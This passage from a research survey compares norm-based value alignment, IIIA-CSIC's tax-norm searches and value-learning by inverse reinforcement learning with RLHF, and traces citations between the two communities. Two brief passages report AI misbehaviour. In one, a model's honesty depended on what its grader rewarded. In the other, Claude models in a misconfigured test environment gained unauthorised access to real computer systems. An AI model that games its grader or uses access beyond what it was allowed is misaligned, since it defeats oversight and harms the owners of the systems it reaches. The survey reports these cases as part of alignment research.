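where x₁ to xₙ are the individual answers. The choice of p determines how much a large disagreement counts compared with several small ones. Suppose five people rate the importance of protecting the environment at 2, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Choice of p | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (the median) | 10 | 7 |
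| 2 | 4.2 (the average) | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Infinity | 6 (midway between the extremes) | 17 | 4 |

With p = 1, the method minimizes total disagreement, which Lera-Leri and colleagues treat as the utilitarian choice. The person who answered 10 has almost no influence, and answering 100 instead would not change the result. With p at infinity, only the person furthest from the consensus matters, which is the egalitarian choice. This protects minorities but also rewards exaggeration. If the person who answered 10 had answered 20, the consensus would rise from 6 to 11. Intermediate values of p trade off these two concerns.

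RLHF also combines people's views, since all the raters' comparisons normally go into one reward model, but the rule for combining them is less visible. For example, suppose 100 raters each rank three answers, 55 in the order A, B, C and 45 in the order B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But when every pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks them by total wins. B has 145 wins, A has 110 and C has 45, so B gets the highest reward, about 0.5 above A.

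If C had not been among the answers, A would have won by 55 to 45, so the pooled reward can depend on which other answers the developers happened to show the raters. B can still be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The pooled reward also does not reflect how strongly raters feel. If 60 raters slightly prefer one answer and 40 find it deeply offensive, the comparisons are the same as if all 100 were nearly indifferent.

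The choice of raters matters too, and the text that language models train on adds further values. Abbo and Belpaeme warn in *Values in Social Robots* that this text reflects the values of only part of the population. Their group assessed several models and found that some aligned more closely with Western-centric values than others.

Pooling comparisons has a practical advantage, because people can give comparisons more easily than numerical ratings of values, and a consensus of badly measured numbers is not very useful. Still, explicit aggregation is better on this point, because people can see and contest the choice of p. Machine-learning developers could do something similar, for instance by fitting a separate reward model to each group of raters and publishing the rule for combining them.

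Researchers could test part of this disagreement by collecting both value ratings and comparisons from one panel, applying each method, and counting how many people in each group reject the result. The counts would show which groups each method serves poorly, but not whether a system should serve the typical person or the person who disagrees most.

### Aligning the rules or the agents

Sierra and colleagues assume that the world changes only through admissible events and through actions that comply with the norms. Under that assumption, a designer who chooses good norms need not know much about the agents. The assumption fits regimented norms well, since nobody can break them, but it doesn't fit tax laws, which people can break.

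In Sierra and colleagues' two-game prisoner's dilemma, the incremental tax did best for equality under full compliance, with a score of −0.57 against −0.60 for no tax. If both players instead pay the tax after the first game, but the player who defects in the second game hides the gain of 9, the totals become 3 and 12. The score then falls to −0.75, which is worse than having no tax. If the defector pays only some of the time, the incremental tax does better than no tax only when the chance of payment is above 84%.

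Montes and Sierra's later simulation does include evaders, but their behaviour is fixed, so a higher fine can make them poorer but can't deter them. Real people, and software agents that learn, would respond to the fine, so the norms the search found may not be the best for them.

Some multi-agent researchers no longer assume full compliance with norms. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026, AAMAS) use "norm" to mean an expectation that people and their software agents may break if they can justify doing so. A system is in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can follow both. When norms and values conflict, widespread violations and distrust of institutions may follow.

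An equilibrium can break down when members differ in what they value, or discover their values only when they have to act on them. It can also break down when new members arrive or circumstances change. For example, a rule that requires vaccination may remain in force after the pandemic that justified it has ended. Ajmeri and colleagues would have the organisation revise its norms and members reconsider their values. If members never reconsidered, the organisation would have to keep changing its norms to suit passing preferences and write ever more complicated rules.

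Compliance alone is a poor measure of success, because people may follow a norm out of conviction or out of fear of punishment. If they act out of fear, they will probably stop when enforcement ends. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in o3's late checkpoint, whose honesty depended on what the grader rewarded. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that separate the two motives, and ways to estimate how much misalignment a system can have before its members abandon a norm. They set out a research agenda and report no experiments, so their work doesn't show whether such measures would be reliable.

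A well-aligned agent would behave decently even where no rule applies or enforcement fails, but a platform's host usually cannot retrain other people's agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet, and the models then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents suggest that rules and aligned agents are both needed, each as a safeguard for when the other fails, though Anthropic does not draw this conclusion.

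It would be useful to measure how much each kind of alignment can achieve when the other is imperfect. Researchers could repeat the search for tax norms with agents that learn to evade taxes whenever doing so is profitable, and check whether the same norms still rank highest. They could also place language models with different training under the same norms, gradually weaken enforcement, and record when each model starts to break the norms.

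### Simulations, pilots and mass use

IIIA-CSIC's published tests are small, yet just the first generation of the search for tax norms took 50,000 simulations. Explaining the result also takes more computation as the number of norms grows. An exact Shapley value requires the alignment of every combination of norms, of which there are 16 for four norms and more than a million for 20. At 500 simulations per combination, 20 norms would require over 500 million simulations. Estimating the value from a sample of combinations would take fewer simulations but be less precise.

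Defining values is a bigger obstacle than limited computing power. The uHelp app needed a new definition of fairness for its second community, and a general-purpose language model receives requests from far more settings than any team could study one by one.

VALAWAI is the main attempt to apply value-aware AI outside simulation, and it covers social media, social robots and medical decisions. The Spanish National Research Council coordinates the project, and the European Innovation Council is funding it with about €3.9 million.

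The progress report CORDIS published for the period to March 2025 mostly describes preparation. In all three areas, the partners had started collecting data and holding focus groups, and they were still setting up experiments on the harms of existing AI. The report gives one empirical finding for social media, which is that the moral values people express help to separate viewpoints more finely in the online debate about immigration. The researchers hope to use this to recommend posts from the opposing side that are close to a user's own moral outlook, but the finding does not show that such recommendations would improve the debate.

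Abbo and Belpaeme demonstrated a dialogue system in six conversations with a Furhat robot that could use visual input, too few to establish a benefit. They had also held a focus group with people aged 15 to 29, who saw home robots mainly as tools for chores and worried most about safety and privacy. They reviewed two decades of research on human-robot interaction and found 26 recurring concerns, which they grouped under eight values. They had not yet built the full architecture or tested it with users. Their design relies on language models to understand everyday situations, which suggests that hand-written definitions alone would not be enough in a home.

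The medical tools are also meant to assess whole treatment protocols, but the report gives no figures on whether they change doctors' decisions or benefit patients. CORDIS also lists project reports on behavioural testing and user studies, but describes them as covering how people perceive and trust such systems. An undated EIC project profile still lists real-world validation as a task for the final phase. The published summaries therefore contain no measurement of whether value-aware systems lead to better decisions, which is the project's central promise.

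Machine-learning methods have reached the public on a far larger scale. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that developers can use the methods in general-purpose products, which nobody has shown for IIIA-CSIC's formulas, but it does not prove that the products are aligned. Kutasov and colleagues relied on fictional dilemmas and automated audits, and they acknowledge that neither can rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

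A fair comparison would test both approaches in a setting where both can work. A hospital could give some doctors a tool based on explicit definitions of the medical principles, give others a general-purpose model that has the same principles in writing, and let a third group work as usual. Independent doctors and patients could then judge the decisions without knowing which group had made them.

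## Methods that combine the two, and how far the communities cite each other

Some researchers name the values in advance, as IIIA-CSIC does, but use machine learning to find out what each value means or how much it matters to someone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in Madrid first learn a separate reward function for each named value, then use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn from an agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value.

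### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

The running example is a driver choosing between a city route and a motorway. The city route is slightly quicker, but the car burns much more fuel there because of congestion. The scores are penalties, so numbers closer to zero are better. This driver gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
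|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The motorway scores higher overall, even though it is slower and the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. It leads by 0.8 in sustainability and trails by 0.3 in efficiency, which counts as 0.6 after weighting. The city route would score higher only if the driver gave efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. Under a strict ranking of values, sustainability would only break ties, so the driver would take the city route.

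"Twice as important" has no fixed meaning until someone has settled how to measure each value, because the effect of the weights depends on the units. If the efficiency scores were doubled to −3.6 and −4.2, the same weights would give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the motorway, and the city route would then score higher.

The method learns the scores from experts, who compare two courses of action on one value at a time and grade how much better one is. The grade comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it measures degree of preference instead of probability, and 0.5 means the two are equally good. Comparing the city route with the motorway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network for each value adjusts its scores until they reproduce the experts' grades.

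Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually collects only judgements of which option is better. Here the size of the difference also matters, because the next step adds the scores for each value into a weighted total. If the network learnt that the motorway is cleaner but put its lead at 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would rank the routes correctly on each value, yet the total would wrongly favour the city route by 0.1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that exact grades of how much better one option is prevent this error, provided a chain of comparisons links all the examples. The learned scores then differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cannot change any choice among those examples.

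Few experts could say that one route is better to a degree of 0.57, so the paper suggests asking people to rate each option on a scale and converting the ratings with the same formula. Ratings of 4 and 3, for example, give a grade of 0.73. This is easier, but it assumes that one point on the scale represents the same amount for every value.

The second step starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each state, shifts the weights to narrow the difference, and repeats. The result is a short, readable list of weights, such as two thirds for efficiency and one third for sustainability.

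### Tests on simulated firefighters and drivers

In the first test, a simulated firefighter in a burning high-rise has to balance professionalism, which means following good practice, with proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. The networks learnt both values from 10,000 graded comparisons. They then ranked more than 98% of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences correctly, however the researchers weighted the two values. The IRL step recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002, and the resulting value systems ranked over 99% of pairs correctly.

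These figures show that the method can recover a definition, but they don't test whether the definition is sound. The paper describes evacuating people as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. Its formula instead takes 0.1 off the score when the firefighter's knowledge is good, and a network that learnt the formula perfectly would learn this mistake too.

The second test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned meanings ranked every test pair correctly, and the learned drivers chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but some of the inferred weights were wrong. For a driver who gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two thirds to efficiency, the algorithm inferred about 15%, 40% and 45%. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so different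 mixtures of efficiency and sustainability explain the same journeys.

Skalse and Abate analysed this ambiguity in ordinary IRL, and naming the values does not remove it. Suppose the same driver moves to a city where one route takes 2 more units of fuel than another but 0.5 fewer units of time, with equal comfort. The faster route is better by about 0.34 under the driver's true weights but worse by 0.07 under the inferred weights. Someone who read the inferred weights as a description of the driver would also wrongly conclude that the driver cares about the environment.

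Real use would be harder than either test. The simulated agents chose by a weighted sum of values, exactly as the method assumes, and other motives only broke ties. The algorithm also learned the weights from the agents' complete policies, whereas an observer of real people would see only a sample of their behaviour. Someone must list the values beforehand, and everyone must mean the same thing by each. The two communities that used the uHelp app, for example, understood fairness differently. Fixed weights also cannot represent a driver who prefers speed on the motorway but sustainability in crowded neighbourhoods, a case that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave for later work.

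The method has no explicit norms. A rule and the chance of punishment for breaking it appear only in the environment's probabilities for what happens after each action. It therefore learns values but does not choose rules. Its learned scores could replace the formulas that Montes and Sierra wrote by hand for their search, though the paper reports no attempt to do this.

### Real choices and several value systems

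The group has also applied its ideas to real choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train journeys nine times. They adapted MaxMin-RLHF, a machine-learning method that sorts people into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model to each group. In their version, the groups share one meaning for each value but weight the values differently. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, refits the model and repeats.

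The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The table shows how well different models matched people's choices and how well the models' scores agreed with the definitions of the values.

| Model | Choices matched | Agreement with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One value system, definitions take priority | 80.7% | 100% |
| Three value systems, definitions take priority | 84.5% | 100% |
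| One value system, definitions do not take priority | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
| Plain reward model without values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

The plain reward model matched about 12 percentage points more choices than the three value systems, which people can interpret, but its scores agreed with the definitions no better than chance. Some of its lead may come from memorisation, because a flexible network can partly memorise the choices it trains on.

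The learning order also mattered. When the researchers fixed the meanings before fitting the weights, a single value system matched only 75.0% of choices. The survey data recorded which journey was better on each value but not by how much, so many sets of scores satisfied the definitions, and for some of those sets no weights worked well. The 2026 method can learn meanings and weights in sequence because it requires graded comparisons.

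The perfect agreement with the definitions means less than it seems to, because the researchers wrote the definitions themselves. They counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where a journey was better on only one of these, they left the ranking to the model. The single value system put 99% of its weight on comfort, which the paper suggests may be a result of this freedom. If so, "comfort" may partly stand for whatever else predicted people's choices.

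The groups themselves are more convincing. About 262 people mainly valued comfort, 88 mainly valued time and 38 mainly valued cost. The algorithm was not given people's reasons for travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, twice their share of the sample.

### Learning formulas from doctors and training agents on written values

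IIIA-CSIC's study with Hospital del Mar uses doctors' judgments to find a formula instead of training a neural network. Osman describes a collection of cases that each record a patient's condition, an action and the condition afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, harmed or did not affect each of the four principles of medical ethics. An evolutionary algorithm then repeatedly varies the most successful candidate formulas to search for those that best fit the doctors' answers.

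If this works, doctors could read the formula for autonomy and object to it. Osman describes the study as under way and gives no results. How often the doctors agree with one another will matter, because a single formula cannot fit people who mean different things by the same principle.

Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, who include several of Serramia's co-authors, start with written values and train an agent on them. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' summary, the designer supplies a ranking of values and a set of norms, and expresses both as reward functions. The agent then learns to pursue its own goals while respecting the norms and the ranking. It does this through multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate instead of combining them at the start.

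Unlike the Madrid method, this brings norms into an agent's training. But the designer must still define the values and control the training, so the approach does not suit platforms where other people own the agents.

### Who cites whom

Reference lists give some evidence of how much the two communities read each other, but the few papers sampled below cannot show how common cross-citation is in either field.

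On the norms side, the Madrid group draws on both literatures. The 2026 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cites the founding work on IRL, cooperative IRL and RLHF alongside Sierra, Montes, Osman and Serramia. Osman's overview of value-aware AI proposes to learn the meaning of values from human feedback or by observing behaviour, which is what RLHF and IRL were built to do. Yet it discusses no work on either method, and cites Russell only for the goal of alignment.

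The clearest citation in the other direction is by Barez and Torr (2023), of the University of Oxford's engineering department, who say in *Measuring Value Alignment* that their work builds on ideas from Sierra and colleagues. Their measure, which is almost the same, averages how much each step under a norm improves the world with respect to a value, and they use the same example of a salary under a 20% tax. They also cite machine-learning research on reward modelling and on agents that exploit flawed rewards.

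Their own example is a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe, so nothing changes and the alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it can move from safe to unsafe to an accident, and the alignment is about −0.22. The measure ranks these two norms sensibly, but a norm that left the car permanently in an accident would also score 0, because nothing would change either. Montes and Sierra had already avoided this problem by scoring the final state itself.

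Barez and Torr report no experiment. They suggest testing the idea on data from the European Values Study, which Serramia and colleagues used in the same year, but they do not cite that group or mention Montes and Sierra's search for norms. They do discuss a 2016 method for evaluating how far agents comply with norms, whose authors include Sascha Ossowski of the Madrid group and Pablo Noriega, one of Sierra's co-authors.

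Two later papers reach conclusions close to IIIA-CSIC's by different reasoning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which treats human values as preferences that a system should satisfy. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses those reasons and values. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, and some values may have no common scale. Combining many people's preferences is a further problem, because the result may not reflect what is good for them or what they could accept.

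Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. This resembles IIIA-CSIC's practice of asking what a value means in one community and choosing norms for that setting. But the argument about a common scale also counts against the Madrid method, which adds all values into one total. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. These may include choosing a train, but perhaps not a doctor's choice between a patient's autonomy and health.

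The introduction to *Beyond Preferences* lists ten earlier works that debate preferentist assumptions, none of them from IIIA-CSIC. That list is a small part of the paper's sources, so it is weak evidence of a citation gap between the two communities.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough, because the operator may be a company or state whose goals conflict with other people's. AI systems and institutions therefore need to be aligned together. IIIA-CSIC's work on norms has a similar motive, since it concerns which rules a whole system should have.

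Edelman and colleagues reject both preferences and plain text as ways to represent values. Preferences alone can't be used to tell someone who values an app from someone addicted to it. Text has too little structure to settle hard cases. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another and to people's reasons, without dictating which values to hold.

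One method they favour is moral graph elicitation, in which participants describe what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and their answers form a map of which values people consider more complete. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

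The results with written principles that Kutasov and colleagues reported in 2026 somewhat weaken the objection to plain text. But they do not settle whether a model applies the principles consistently in every context, which is the main worry in *Full-Stack Alignment*.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy would have been a natural candidate to cite, because it organises values into related concepts and gives them measurable meanings, although it does not set out people's reasons for holding them. Yet none of the 177 references in Edelman and colleagues' paper is by an IIIA-CSIC author. The only link is indirect, through a citation of Barez and Torr, and Barez is also one of Edelman's co-authors. The paper also cites work co-written by Zhi-Xuan on a method for learning norms, which appeared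 about 20 pages before Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy in the same 2024 conference proceedings.

Conflicting definitions may be part of the reason. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) is a University of Bath review of 172 papers. The reviewers found that some researchers define value alignment as coordinating the objective functions of humans and machines, a view they trace to the paper on cooperative IRL. Serramia and colleagues define it through preferences between norms, a definition the reviewers describe as "far removed" from the others. Other papers state only a broad goal, and some give no definition. A researcher who thinks of alignment as matching objectives might not recognise a paper about tax rules as work on the same problem.

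McKinlay and colleagues were familiar with norms when they wrote their review, since De Vos, one of the reviewers, also worked with Ajmeri on how norms and values can come into balance. The review also drew on work from IIIA-CSIC, and a paper led by Noriega supplied more passages than any other for two of its six themes. The reviewers propose a definition of alignment broad enough for both communities, as a continuing process of expressing abstract values and putting them into practice in different contexts. Their literature search ended in November 2023, before the Madrid group published its two combined methods.
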